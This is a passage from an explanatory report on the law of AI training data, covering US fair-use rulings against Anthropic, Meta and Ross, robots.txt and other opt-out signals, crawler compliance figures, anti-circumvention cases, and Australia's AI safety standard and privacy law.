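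A panel of the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026. Writing for the panel in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The panel found that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright protection, and that Ross had used them for a very similar purpose and in direct competition with their owner. Ross had run advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw.

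The ruling binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, but not those in California, where copyright owners have brought many of the cases against AI companies. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the panel stressed that this was not a generative AI case. A chatbot trained on novels isn't a direct substitute for any one of them the way Ross was for Westlaw.

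On 2 December the full court refused Ross's request to reconsider, and Ross's lawyers now plan to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*. The Supreme Court accepts only a small share of such requests.

### Bartz v Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries and kept them as a permanent collection. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Three authors sued in 2024 but did not claim that Claude had given users copies of their books.

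In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled separately on each way Anthropic had used the books. He found training "exceedingly transformative" and therefore fair use. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because it only replaced a paper copy with a digital one. But building a permanent library from pirated copies was not fair use, even if Anthropic later trained models on some of them.

The ruling on the pirated library exposed Anthropic to large damages. Without proof of the owner's loss, a US judge or jury can award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The maximum for about 482,000 books would have exceeded $72 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book before legal costs.

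Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement on 20 July 2026, and authors and publishers had claimed about 91 per cent of the books by then, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). She rejected objections that the sum was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026).

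The payment compensates owners for Anthropic's use of pirated copies, not for training, which Alsup had already held was lawful. Under his ruling, a company that bought or scanned each book would owe the authors nothing more. The class included only books whose owners had registered them with the U.S. Copyright Office in time.

### Kadrey v Meta

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same federal court decided the case that thirteen authors had brought against Meta for training Llama on their books, which it had downloaded from pirate libraries. PayAuthors' case tracker entry, *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), reports that Chhabria found the use highly transformative and said that the authors therefore had to win decisively on market harm. They had no meaningful evidence of market harm. Tests designed to make Llama reproduce the books had produced no more than about 50 words from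 any of them.

Chhabria nevertheless wrote that companies will often need permission to train on copyrighted works. He said Meta won because the thirteen authors who sued made the wrong arguments, and that the ruling covers only them.

The case continues over the authors' claim that Meta distributed their books through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that usually makes people who download a file upload pieces of it to others. Meta replies that any uploading was "part-and-parcel" of a fair use, according to Van der Sar's *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*. In June 2026 the authors asked Chhabria for permission to appeal his training ruling.

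### Where the American judges disagree

| | Bibas (*Ross*) | Alsup (*Bartz*) | Chhabria (*Kadrey*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was training transformative? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Do pirated sources matter? | Not at issue | Yes, a pirated library infringes even if later training is fair | They are relevant, but part of the wider purpose |
| Do lost fees for training licences count? | Yes | No | No |
| Does competition from the model's output count? | Yes, Ross's tool could replace Westlaw | No, if the output doesn't copy the books | Yes, with evidence |

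Alsup asked whether Anthropic had a right to each copy when making it, and doubted that any company could justify pirating a book it could have bought. Chhabria thought that judging a download requires considering its purpose. If the training was fair, the download might be too, though he left room for evidence that Meta's downloading had helped the pirate sites. The U.S. Copyright Office took a middle position in its 2025 study, saying that knowingly using pirated works should count against a developer but not settle the case.

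Alsup's approach gives companies a strong reason to buy books. Chhabria's fits better with treating fair use as a single judgment about a whole course of conduct, but it lets a company avoid paying for even one copy of a book when copies are for sale.

Alsup and Chhabria disagreed even more openly about competition. Alsup compared the authors' complaint to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competing authors. Chhabria thought the comparison was a poor one because one person with a model can produce a vast number of books very quickly. He called the result market dilution. In his view, well-known novelists might lose few readers, but large numbers of cheap romances or thrillers could take sales from unknown writers and discourage them from writing.

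The statute gives Chhabria some support because it refers broadly to the effect on the "potential market for or value of" a work. But copyright does not normally protect an author against rivals who copy nothing protectable. An author would also have to link the flood of competing works to the use of her own book, and a model trained without it would probably write thrillers just as well. The dilution argument may therefore work better for a large publisher or a class of authors than for one writer.

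Both California judges refused to count lost licence fees because the argument for counting them is circular. A developer owes a fee only if it needs permission, and the court has to decide whether it does. Bibas did count them. As more developers pay for training data, owners can point to real sales rather than a hypothetical market, which weakens the circularity objection but doesn't remove it.

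The next ruling may come from another California judge, Eumi Lee, in music publishers' 2023 case against Anthropic over song lyrics. She heard arguments on 21 October 2026 without ruling, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). The publishers say that Claude can produce competing lyrics, which is the market argument that Chhabria found missing in *Kadrey*. At a later hearing, Lee called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the types of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

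### The photographer's position

If the photographer lives in Germany and posts the portrait on her website without a reservation, a developer may copy it for training under the general TDM exception and owes her nothing. Adding a reservation later should stop new copying for commercial training but probably won't make the earlier copying unlawful. A nonprofit research organisation could copy the portrait with or without a reservation.

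She has a better claim if the model reproduces the portrait when someone types her friend's name. Under the Munich court's reasoning, the weights then contain an unlawful copy, even if the developer was allowed to train on the picture. An appeal court may reject that reasoning, and she would first have to find the right prompt.

Only the copyright owner can reserve rights, so the friend cannot. But the photographer's robots.txt file can still help the friend under the CNIL's scraping guidance.

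In the United States, the developer would argue fair use. The portrait is creative and the developer copied all of it, which helps the photographer. Alsup and Chhabria would probably both consider the training transformative, and she could not argue that the source was pirated, because she posted the picture openly. Chhabria's theory of market harm fits her case well, since people can use an image generator to make portraits they might otherwise have commissioned. She would need evidence that portrait photographers were losing work as a result.

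Money may be the bigger obstacle. An American photographer must register the picture with the U.S. Copyright Office before she can sue. She can claim statutory damages, which led to the Anthropic settlement, only if she registered the picture before the infringement began or within three months of publication. Otherwise she must prove her own loss or the developer's profit from the picture, and for one portrait among billions, either amount could be less than the cost of filing the case.

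## Machine-readable opt-outs and crawler blocks, 2023 to 2026

A European copyright owner's opt-out works only if the developer's software can find it before copying the work. Owners usually put it in the website's robots.txt file. In August 2023 OpenAI announced that its training crawler, GPTBot, would follow these files, and other developers have since published the names of their crawlers so that owners can block them.

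### How robots.txt works

Website owners have used robots.txt since 1994. The file sits at the top level of a website, and a cooperative crawler reads it before fetching other pages. With this file, the photographer would admit OpenAI's search crawler and refuse its training crawler:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /clients/
```

Each group of lines begins with a crawler's name, and a slash on its own means the whole website. GPTBot should therefore stay away, while OAI-SearchBot, which finds pages for ChatGPT's search feature, may read everything. The asterisk covers only crawlers that have no group of their own (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, 2026), so OAI-SearchBot may read the clients' folder too, unless the photographer repeats the restriction in its group.

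The asterisk rule in the photographer's robots.txt file applies to every crawler the file doesn't name, so it allows Anthropic's training crawler, ClaudeBot, to copy the portrait. To refuse ClaudeBot, she has to name it, along with Common Crawl's CCBot and any others she knows of. She could instead use the asterisk to refuse all crawlers and name only the ones she wants to allow, but that would also exclude any search engine she forgot to name.

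None of this physically stops a crawler, because the photographer's server sends the page to any program that requests it, including one that never reads robots.txt. According to RFC 9309, the technical standard for robots.txt files, the rules "are not a form of access authorization".

The file covers only the photographer's own website. If a magazine republishes the portrait online, the magazine's file applies to that copy. A new rule also does not remove anything from existing datasets. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, sampled FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational text drawn from Common Crawl. Over 20 per cent of the text gathered before 2024 came from websites that were blocking Common Crawl's crawler by August 2025. They also point out that a page can enter a training set if a user asks a chatbot to read it and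 the company trains on its users' conversations.

### Formats that describe the use

A robots.txt rule controls which crawlers fetch a page, not what their operators do with it. A photographer can allow search but block training only if a company gives each use its own crawler name. Newer formats specify the use, such as search or training, rather than the crawler.

A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium wrote the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) for the EU's copyright opt-out. A website sets "tdm-reservation" to 1, which addresses every developer, and can link to its licensing terms. TDMRep remains a community specification, not a full web standard. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, helped develop it and also co-created a data-mining field inside photograph files. The field can stay with a photograph when it is copied to other websites, provided they don't remove it.

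Few websites have adopted such signals. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found the "noai" tag, another opt-out placed in the page itself, on fewer than 0.2 per cent of the websites they analysed, and they cite similarly low use of TDMRep.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, is trying to agree on a common vocabulary. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), the August 2026 draft, proposes two labels, so that `train-ai=n, search=y` would refuse training and permit search. It defines AI training as changing the parameters of a model that generates synthetic content, which would exclude a face-recognition system like Clearview's. Permitting search also permits training models used only for search. If two signals conflict, the stricter one applies.

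The IETF working group had dropped many of the contentious terms by March 2026, according to its minutes (IETF, 2026). It aimed to finish the standards in August, but that month's draft still carried a notice that it did not reflect the group's consensus.

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) lets a publisher attach licence terms, including payment, to its content. According to the RSL Collective's *Written evidence (AIC0023)* to the UK Parliament, a publisher can stay in ordinary web search while reserving or licensing the use of its content for training and AI summaries. The RSL Technical Steering Committee (2025) released version 1.0 on 10 December 2025 and counted more than 1,500 organisations as supporters. Developers can therefore implement RSL now, but to make crawler operators pay, a publisher also needs some way to withhold its pages.

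### Blocking and charging at the network level

Cloudflare handles traffic for more than 20 per cent of web domains. Because it sits between a website and its visitors, it can refuse a crawler's request before it reaches the site. In July 2025 it introduced default blocking of AI crawlers and began testing a system that let publishers charge for each crawl, according to ITPro's *Cloudflare says AI companies have been scraping content without limits*. A year later it switched to charging when an AI company uses the content in its results, according to *Cloudflare tightens AI crawler controls for publishers* (Lagonsin, 2026). Its first partners included the search company You.com.

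In July 2026 Cloudflare also gave customers separate controls for search, training and "agents", programs that fetch a page at a person's request. Lee and Becker announced in *Your site, your rules* that from 15 September new domains would by default block training crawlers and agents on pages with advertising. The change also covers existing free customers who have not altered their settings, according to The Next Web (2026). If the photographer's website carries no advertising, she has to switch the block on herself.

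Under its new rules, Cloudflare treats a crawler that combines search with training as a training crawler, and it puts Googlebot, Google's main crawler, in that group. A site owner might hesitate to block training crawlers because they could lose visitors from Google unless they opt out of this part of the change.

Network blocks also depend on recognising the crawler. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) tested blocks on news websites, which reacted only to the name a program declared in its request. A dishonest crawler can give a different name. Cloudflare also refuses bots it has not verified, though some still get through by posing as human visitors.

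### How many websites refuse AI crawlers

In 2024, the audit *Consent in Crisis*, by Longpre and colleagues, examined 14,000 websites behind widely used training datasets. It found that restrictions had risen rapidly in 2023 and 2024, most often against OpenAI, and that many websites' terms of service did not match their robots.txt files. Later studies show how much the answer depends on the type of website:

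| Study | Websites | Share refusing AI crawlers in robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | The million most visited, September 2025 | 10.6% refuse GPTBot |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | The thousand most visited, September 2025 | 25.2% refuse GPTBot |
| Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues | 3,179 reputable news websites, 2025 | 60.0% refuse at least one of 63 AI crawlers |
| Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues | 493 misinformation websites, 2025 | 9.1% refuse at least one of 63 AI crawlers |
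| Mehri and colleagues | 569 startups, October 2026 | 3.2% refuse at least one of seven training crawlers |

News publishers have valuable text that they can sometimes license. The share of reputable news websites refusing at least one AI crawler rose from 23 per cent in September 2023 to nearly 60 per cent in May 2025, according to archived files. Startups, by contrast, mostly want people to find them. Mehri and colleagues, who run a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers, drew a random sample from a directory of startups and fixed their classification rules before reading the files. They found that 82.1 per cent of the websites did not mention any AI crawler.

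PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) reports that researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers lost about 7 per cent of their weekly traffic within six weeks of blocking AI crawlers. Blocking may also change what models learn from. The share of text from highly factual news sources fell from 0.46 to 0.26 per cent between the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, a large English dataset. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti connect this fall with the growing restrictions on crawlers, but comparing two releases can't show that the restrictions caused it.

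### How often crawlers comply

The best-known training crawlers seem to respect robots.txt. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two 2025 studies that found crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl followed the rules as written. In one of the studies, Kim and colleagues put different robots.txt files on their own servers and recorded what visiting bots did. Compliance varied by type of bot and fell as the rules became stricter.

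TollBit, which monitors bots and sells content licensing services to publishers, reports far more violations. In the last quarter of 2024, 3.3 per cent of AI bots' requests violated robots.txt, rising to 13.26 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 (TollBit, 2025). Digiday reported that the share reached 30 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. These figures cover all AI bots, so they don't show how often training crawlers violate robots.txt.

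Many of the violations come from bots that fetch a page for a user. In the first half of 2026, about 15 per cent of the AI page fetchers that TollBit identified reached forbidden pages on European websites. OpenAI's ChatGPT-User did so on nearly half of the European websites that had refused it by name. OpenAI removed its commitment to robots.txt for this bot in December 2025, and states in its documentation that the rules may not apply when a person requests the page. Anthropic says all three of its bots comply, including the one that fetches pages for users. TollBit counts every request for a forbidden page as a violation, whether or not the operator has promised to comply.

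Bytespider, a crawler run by TikTok's owner ByteDance, also reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European websites that named it. Mehri and colleagues class it as a training crawler, but found no ByteDance documentation to confirm this. Of the 18 startups in their sample that refused a training crawler, 15 refused Bytespider. None of these counts include crawlers that pass for human visitors.

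### When a signal has legal force

Keller and Thomson leave it to each country's law whether anyone has to follow a preference. EU law requires model providers to respect valid reservations but is less clear about which formats they must look for. The Commission has consulted on a list of opt-out formats that providers would be expected to respect, and plans to review the list at least every two years, according to CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*. If the photographer used a listed format, a developer would find it hard to argue that its software could not read her reservation. An unlisted format could still be valid, since the copyright directive does not limit owners to a list, but she might have to prove it was machine-readable.

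Under the GDPR, a robots.txt file does not count as an objection by a person who didn't write it, though it can still help that person under the French regulator's scraping guidance. No US federal statute gives robots.txt such an effect.

### Global Privacy Control

Global Privacy Control (GPC) is a browser setting that people can use to tell every website they visit not to sell or share their personal information. Under California's CCPA regulations, a business that sells or shares such information must treat the GPC signal as a valid opt-out.

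On 8 October 2026 the California Privacy Protection Agency proposed amendments to these rules in its *Proposed Text of Regulations (Opt-out Preference Signals (OOPS))* (2026). Under the proposed text, a business must apply an opt-out preference signal to the browser or device, to any associated profile, and to the person's account if they are logged in. It may not demand extra information first, and it must show on its website whether it has honoured the signal. If the person later visits without the signal, the business may not treat that as consent.

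Like the opt-out right it invokes, GPC covers the sale of personal data but not a company's own use of it. If a customer of a photo-storage company sends the signal, the company must stop selling that customer's albums to an AI developer. GPC does not stop the company from training its own model on the albums, although the CCPA's limits on changing the purpose for which data is used may.

Global Privacy Control (GPC) helps the friend even less, because her browser sends the signal only to websites she visits. A crawler that copies the portrait from the photographer's website never receives it.

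### Whether a barrier controls access

American copyright owners have also tried to use the law against breaking digital locks. Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act, added by the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, prohibits circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. It also prohibits supplying tools to circumvent these measures or measures that prevent copying. A measure controls access if it ordinarily requires people to apply information (such as a password), a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. Owners can claim $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proving a loss, so damages for crawling could quickly become large.

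The publisher Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI had broken this rule by ignoring its robots.txt files. In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, of the federal court in Manhattan, dismissed the claim. He compared robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass", according to MLex's *US judge rules for OpenAI, says robots.txt files don't control access* (2025). A crawler only has to disregard the file to get past it, so Stein also found no circumvention. He refused to let Ziff Davis add allegations about how OpenAI and the industry understood these files, according to the order reproduced in *Judge Stein on robots.txt* (2025).

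Anti-bot systems restrict access to web pages. Google's SearchGuard, for example, requires visitors' browsers to complete small technical challenges, or shows visitors a CAPTCHA, before they can see search results. In July 2026, two federal judges considered whether bypassing SearchGuard was illegal, and their rulings support different answers.

Google sued SerpApi, which scrapes Google's search results and sells access to them. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in California dismissed the whole suit on 20 July, according to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026). She permanently rejected the claim for results that contain no copyrighted material, but gave Google 21 days to revise the part about copyrighted images in its information panels. Google had also given too little detail about its licences from the material's owners.

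Reddit sued SerpApi and the AI search company Perplexity, alleging that they got past Google's SearchGuard to collect Reddit posts from its search results. Judge Paul Engelmayer in New York let the main circumvention claims proceed and accepted that SearchGuard controls access, according to MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026). He dismissed a separate claim that SerpApi had supplied tools for defeating copy protection. Reddit's users generally own the copyright in their posts, but he found it plausible, given Reddit's user agreement and its partnership with Google, that Reddit had authorised Google to protect those posts. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains that Reddit did not have to approve SearchGuard specifically. The case is at an early stage, and Reddit still has to prove its allegations.

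The photographer would not have the ownership problem that hurt Google, because she holds the copyright in her portrait. If she put her gallery behind a login and a crawler broke through it, she would have a much stronger claim than Ziff Davis had. The friend would probably have no claim under Section 1201, which protects access to copyrighted works and not the privacy of the people in them.

The EU's 2001 copyright directive requires member states to ban knowingly circumventing effective technological measures. These include access controls, encryption and copy controls that restrict uses the owner has not authorised. A login fits this definition well, but a robots.txt file fits it poorly because it restricts nothing by itself. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that a website needs the copyright owner's permission to show the public pictures hosted elsewhere if doing so circumvents measures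 the owner has adopted or required to prevent such display.

American law prohibits only the supply of tools for circumventing a copy control, whereas EU law also prohibits the act itself. An artist would still struggle to use either law against a company that removes Glaze's noise from a picture, because the noise doesn't stop anyone from opening or copying the picture.

Australia's Copyright Act lets a copyright owner sue a person who circumvents an access control and knew, or should have known, they were doing so. The owner must have used or permitted the control in connection with exercising the copyright. A password on the photographer's gallery could qualify, but a robots.txt file would face much the same objection as in New York, since the crawler can open the page without bypassing anything.

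## Australia's AI safety standard and privacy law, 2024 to 2026

In September 2024 the Australian government published its Voluntary AI Safety Standard and, on the same day, proposed mandatory rules for high-risk AI. The government left the mandatory rules out of its national AI plan in December 2025. The main legal concerns for a developer that scrapes the friend's portrait in Australia are therefore copyright law and the Privacy Act 1988. The standard mostly covers the records a developer should keep, while the Privacy Act determines whether the developer may collect the portrait.

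### Who the standard is for

The standard covers "developers", which build AI models and systems, and "deployers", which use AI to provide a product or service. The first version concentrates on deployers. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources said that most Australian businesses using AI are deployers and that they needed guidance most. It left the more complex advice for developers to a later version, so the first version gives the least guidance to the companies that collect training data.

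The ten guardrails are, in brief:

1. Make someone accountable for AI use and plan how to comply with the law.
2. Assess and manage risks.
3. Protect AI systems and manage the quality and origin of data.
4. Test systems before use and monitor them afterwards.
5. Keep humans able to intervene.
6. Tell people when they are dealing with AI or with content it generated.
7. Give affected people a way to challenge how the organisation uses AI.
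8. Share information with other organisations in the supply chain.
9. Keep records that let outsiders check compliance with the guardrails.
10. Consult the people the system affects, with attention to safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness.

The standard also advises deployers on buying AI. A bank that licenses an image generator, for example, should make sure that the supplier manages data quality, provenance and privacy properly, and put this in the contract. A large customer could use such a contract to find out whether the supplier trained on scraped portraits, but a small business with a monthly subscription to an American model has little chance of negotiating one.

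### What the standard recommends for training data

Most of the advice on training data is in guardrail 3. An organisation should review its privacy policies to make sure they cover the use of personal information for training. It should also set up a process for managing its rights to use data, including intellectual property, privacy, confidentiality and contractual rights. For each AI system, it should then document where the data came from and what it may do with them. An organisation that followed guardrails 3 and 9 would need records like these for the portrait:

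| What to document | What this means for the portrait |
|---|---|
| The source of the data and how the organisation collected them | The photographer's website and the crawler, or the public dataset that linked to the picture |
| The types of data, including personal and sensitive data | A face and a full name, and perhaps religious dress |
| Rights to use the data | The photographer's licence, or the reason for thinking that none is necessary |
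| How the organisation applied the Australian Privacy Principles | Why it was fair and necessary to collect the picture, and what the organisation did about notifying the friend |
| Requirements for quality, provenance and preparation | Whether to blur faces or remove names from captions |
| An entry in an inventory of AI systems | The training dataset and its origin, with the risks and the dates of reviews |

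The standard does not call for a separate entry for each picture, so a developer could describe a whole crawl in one entry without mentioning the friend. The developer could also record that it has no licence from the photographer, since this guardrail covers documenting rights, not obtaining them. That record might be useful evidence if the photographer sued.

Under guardrail 8, developers should tell deployers as much as possible about how they managed training data, including its quality, known bias and provenance, "while protecting commercially sensitive information". Many developers treat the sources of their data as a trade secret, so this exception could leave deployers with very little information. The EU's AI Act makes developers publish at least a summary of their training data.

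The friend has no right to see any of these records. An organisation should report the origin of its data to "stakeholders" only where appropriate. Guardrail 7 could be more useful to her because it recommends a channel for concerns and requests for remediation, with a named person in charge. She could ask the developer to remove the portrait, but the developer would decide how to respond.

The standard goes further on data from or about First Nations communities. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources says organisations should respect Indigenous Data Sovereignty Principles, which require free, prior and informed consent from the relevant communities before an AI project begins. Communities must also be able to withdraw consent if the data is used in ways they did not agree to. Unlike consent in privacy law, this consent comes from the community rather than the individual,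 and a company that scrapes the web indiscriminately would find it very hard to obtain.

All of this is optional, so the photographer and the friend would have to rely on existing law. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, this includes privacy, copyright, confidence and contract law, as well as consumer law, which may apply to unfair data collection. An app that promised not to train on its customers' photographs and then did so could face a claim of misleading conduct, much as Everalbum did in the United States.

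### The proposal for mandatory guardrails

The government meant the standard to prepare companies for legislation, and said the guardrails set expectations for what future law might look like. It aligned the first nine closely with its proposed mandatory guardrails. The tenth mandatory guardrail would have required conformity assessments, which check whether a system meets the rules. Companies that kept the voluntary records would already have had much of the evidence for these assessments.

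The mandatory guardrails would have applied to developers and deployers of high-risk AI. The government proposed to judge most systems by their intended or foreseeable uses, and to treat the most capable general-purpose models as high-risk because nobody can foresee all their uses. A large image or language model could therefore have come under binding rules on data governance and provenance. The government offered three ways to enact the guardrails: amending existing laws one by one, passing a framework law that would adapt existing ones, or passing a single AI act for the whole economy.

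The Australian government did not introduce the mandatory guardrails it had proposed. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing work on them until regulators had looked for gaps in existing law. The National AI Plan, published on 2 December 2025, relied on existing laws and regulators, and on a new AI Safety Institute to study risks and advise the government. Companies therefore lost the main legal incentive for following the AI safety standard early.

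Few figures show how many organisations follow the standard, because they do not have to register or tell anyone that they do. The Responsible AI Index, a business survey released alongside the standard in September 2024, found that 78 per cent of businesses believed they were using AI safely and responsibly, but only 29 per cent were doing so by the survey's measure. Those figures predate any effect the standard could have had, but they are a reason to be cautious about companies' own claims to follow it.

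### From ten guardrails to six practices

On 21 October 2025 the government published the Guidance for AI Adoption, which it says updates and simplifies the standard. The guidance has six practices: decide who is accountable, understand impacts and plan for them, measure and manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and maintain human control. There is a short version for organisations starting out with AI and a longer one for those with more complex needs, including developers.

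None of the six headings mentions data, whereas the old standard had a guardrail devoted to it. Most of that guardrail's content remains in the longer version, under testing and monitoring. An organisation should still document its data sources and manage its rights to use data, including copyright and privacy. A developer that follows the longer version would keep much the same records about the portrait as before. The change may matter more to a small company that reads only the short version and no longer sees the origin of data listed as a main topic.

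In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a new Office of AI to coordinate AI policy and regulation, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026). The mandatory standards in the title cover the electricity and water that data centres use, not the data they hold. The government left copyright reform unresolved.

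### What the Privacy Act requires

The Privacy Act's thirteen Australian Privacy Principles (APPs) apply to government agencies and to most organisations with an annual turnover above A$3 million. They can also bind a foreign company that carries on business in Australia, as they did Clearview. Smaller businesses are exempt, with exceptions such as health service providers and businesses that trade in personal information. A startup with little revenue could therefore scrape the portrait and train its own model without having to follow the APPs. The photographer's own business is probably exempt too, so the friend could not use the APPs to make her take the picture down.

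For a larger developer, four of the principles matter most:

- **Collection (APP 3).** An organisation may collect personal information only if it is reasonably necessary for the organisation's functions or activities. It must use lawful and fair means, and collect the information from the person concerned unless that is unreasonable or impracticable.
- **Notice (APP 5).** It must take reasonable steps, if any, to tell the person about the collection.
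- **Use (APP 6).** It may use information for the purpose for which it collected it. Another use needs consent unless the person would reasonably expect it and the new purpose is related to the old one, or another exception applies.
- **Destruction (APP 11).** It must take reasonable steps to destroy or de-identify information that it no longer needs for a permitted purpose.

APP 3 also requires consent for collecting sensitive information, with limited exceptions. Sensitive information includes details of a person's health, ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation, as well as biometric templates. The rule currently has no exception for information that is already public.

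To meet the necessity test, the developer would have to explain why an image model needs the friend's name. The Privacy Commissioner interpreted this test strictly in a determination about 2Apply, an online form for rental applications. According to *A new era for privacy* (Rountree, Guyot and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the law firm Allens, she found that some of the information the form collected was not reasonably necessary, but the determination is under appeal. The means of collection must also be fair, and the regulator's decision against Clearview shows that secretly collecting public photographs can be unfair. As in Europe, a developer training an image generator could reply that its collection was less intrusive.

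The APPs include no general right to erasure. The friend can ask to see her information and have it corrected, and she can complain to the regulator, which can order a company to change its conduct or pay compensation. To have the portrait deleted, she would have to show that the developer should never have collected it or no longer needs it.

### The regulator's guidance on training

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the privacy regulator, applied these rules to generative AI in guidance it published in October 2024. It warned developers not to assume they may train a model on personal information just because it is publicly available. They should consider removing personal information from a dataset, and they must take reasonable steps to make sure the model is accurate, since the APPs cover false information about people as well as true information.

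The OAIC said that many photographs contain sensitive information because they reveal someone's ethnic origin, religion or health. Developers may therefore be unable to scrape such photographs, or take them from someone else's dataset, without consent. That could rule out the friend's portrait, because she has never heard of the developer and cannot have consented. The OAIC's view is stricter than the GDPR, which does not treat an ordinary portrait as biometric data.

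The guidance also covers companies that want to train on information they already hold. A photo-storage company, for example, would have to show that its customers reasonably expected this use when they uploaded their pictures. If it can't clearly show that, the OAIC advises it to ask for consent or offer a meaningful chance to opt out. A brief reference to "improving our services" in an old privacy policy is unlikely to be enough, particularly for customers who joined before generative AI was common.

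The guidance is not binding, but the OAIC enforces the Privacy Act, so a developer that ignores the guidance risks an investigation.

### The I-MED scans

In September 2024 the news site Crikey reported that I-MED, Australia's largest radiology provider, had supplied patients' chest X-rays to train diagnostic software without their knowledge. The software came from Annalise.ai, I-MED's joint venture with the AI company Harrison.ai. Health information is sensitive, so patients might have expected the OAIC to ask whether they had consented.

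The regulator focused on whether the scans were still personal information. Between 2020 and 2022, I-MED gave Annalise.ai fewer than 30 million patient studies, each of which could include several images, and a similar number of diagnostic reports. Before sharing them, I-MED used software to find text in the scans, blacked out text in and around the images, replaced patient identifiers with codes and shifted dates by random amounts. Its contract with Annalise.ai also prohibited attempts to identify patients.

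Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind ended the inquiry in mid-2025. She was satisfied that I-MED had de-identified the data well enough that the Privacy Act no longer applied to them, although a small number of records had mistakenly gone through with personal information in them. The company therefore did not need patients' consent to train on the rest. Her findings came from preliminary inquiries, not a full investigation, and she did not hold that every medical dataset de-identified this way would fall outside the Act.

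The case offers some developers a lawful route, but probably not a developer that wants recognisable portraits. Most people would find it hard to connect a chest X-ray to anyone without a name, date or patient number, but the friend's portrait still shows her face after the developer deletes the caption.

### The privacy tort

Parliament passed the first round of Privacy Act reform on 29 November 2024, according to DataGuidance's *Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Bill 2024 passes both Houses of Parliament* (2024). The act strengthened the OAIC's enforcement powers and required more transparency about automated decisions. It also created a statutory tort that lets individuals sue for serious invasions of privacy. The tort took effect on 10 June 2025.

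A plaintiff must show that someone intentionally or recklessly intruded on their private space or activities, or misused information relating to them. The plaintiff must have had a reasonable expectation of privacy, the invasion must have been serious, and the public interest in the plaintiff's privacy must outweigh any competing public interest. The plaintiff does not have to prove financial loss, and the small-business exemption does not protect a defendant from the claim.

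The friend would have a weak case over the scraping. She let a photographer post her picture on the open web, which makes it hard to claim an expectation of privacy, and including one portrait in a dataset of billions is unlikely to count as a serious invasion. Her case would be stronger if a developer knowingly trained on intimate pictures from a private album, or if its staff learned that the model was revealing her medical records and let it continue.

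### The draft privacy bill of 2026

The second round began on 31 August 2026, when the Attorney-General's Department released a draft bill, the *Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026*, and explained it in a consultation paper, *Privacy Reform* (2026). Rountree and colleagues call the bill the most significant overhaul of Australian privacy law since the APPs took effect in 2014. Most of it applies to organisations in general, but several provisions would change what a developer may do with the portrait.

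The bill would replace the present rules on collection, use and disclosure with one test, under which an organisation may handle personal information only if doing so is lawful and "fair and reasonable in the circumstances". It would have to consider seven matters:

| Matter to consider | How it might apply to the portrait |
|---|---|
| Would a reasonable person expect this? | The picture is public, but the photographer posted it to show her work, not to supply a model |
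| Does it relate to the organisation's activities? | Yes, if the company builds image models |
| Is the organisation transparent? | The friend is unlikely to read a notice on a developer's website |
| Could it use less information, or none that is personal? | It could remove the name, blur the face or license other portraits |
| Does the person have a genuine choice? | The friend has none unless the developer offers an opt-out that she can find |
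| Are the impact on privacy and the risk of harm proportionate to the benefits? | The risk is small unless the model can reproduce the picture, but most of the benefit goes to the developer |
| If the person is a child, what are the child's best interests? | This would be a primary consideration if the friend were under 18 |

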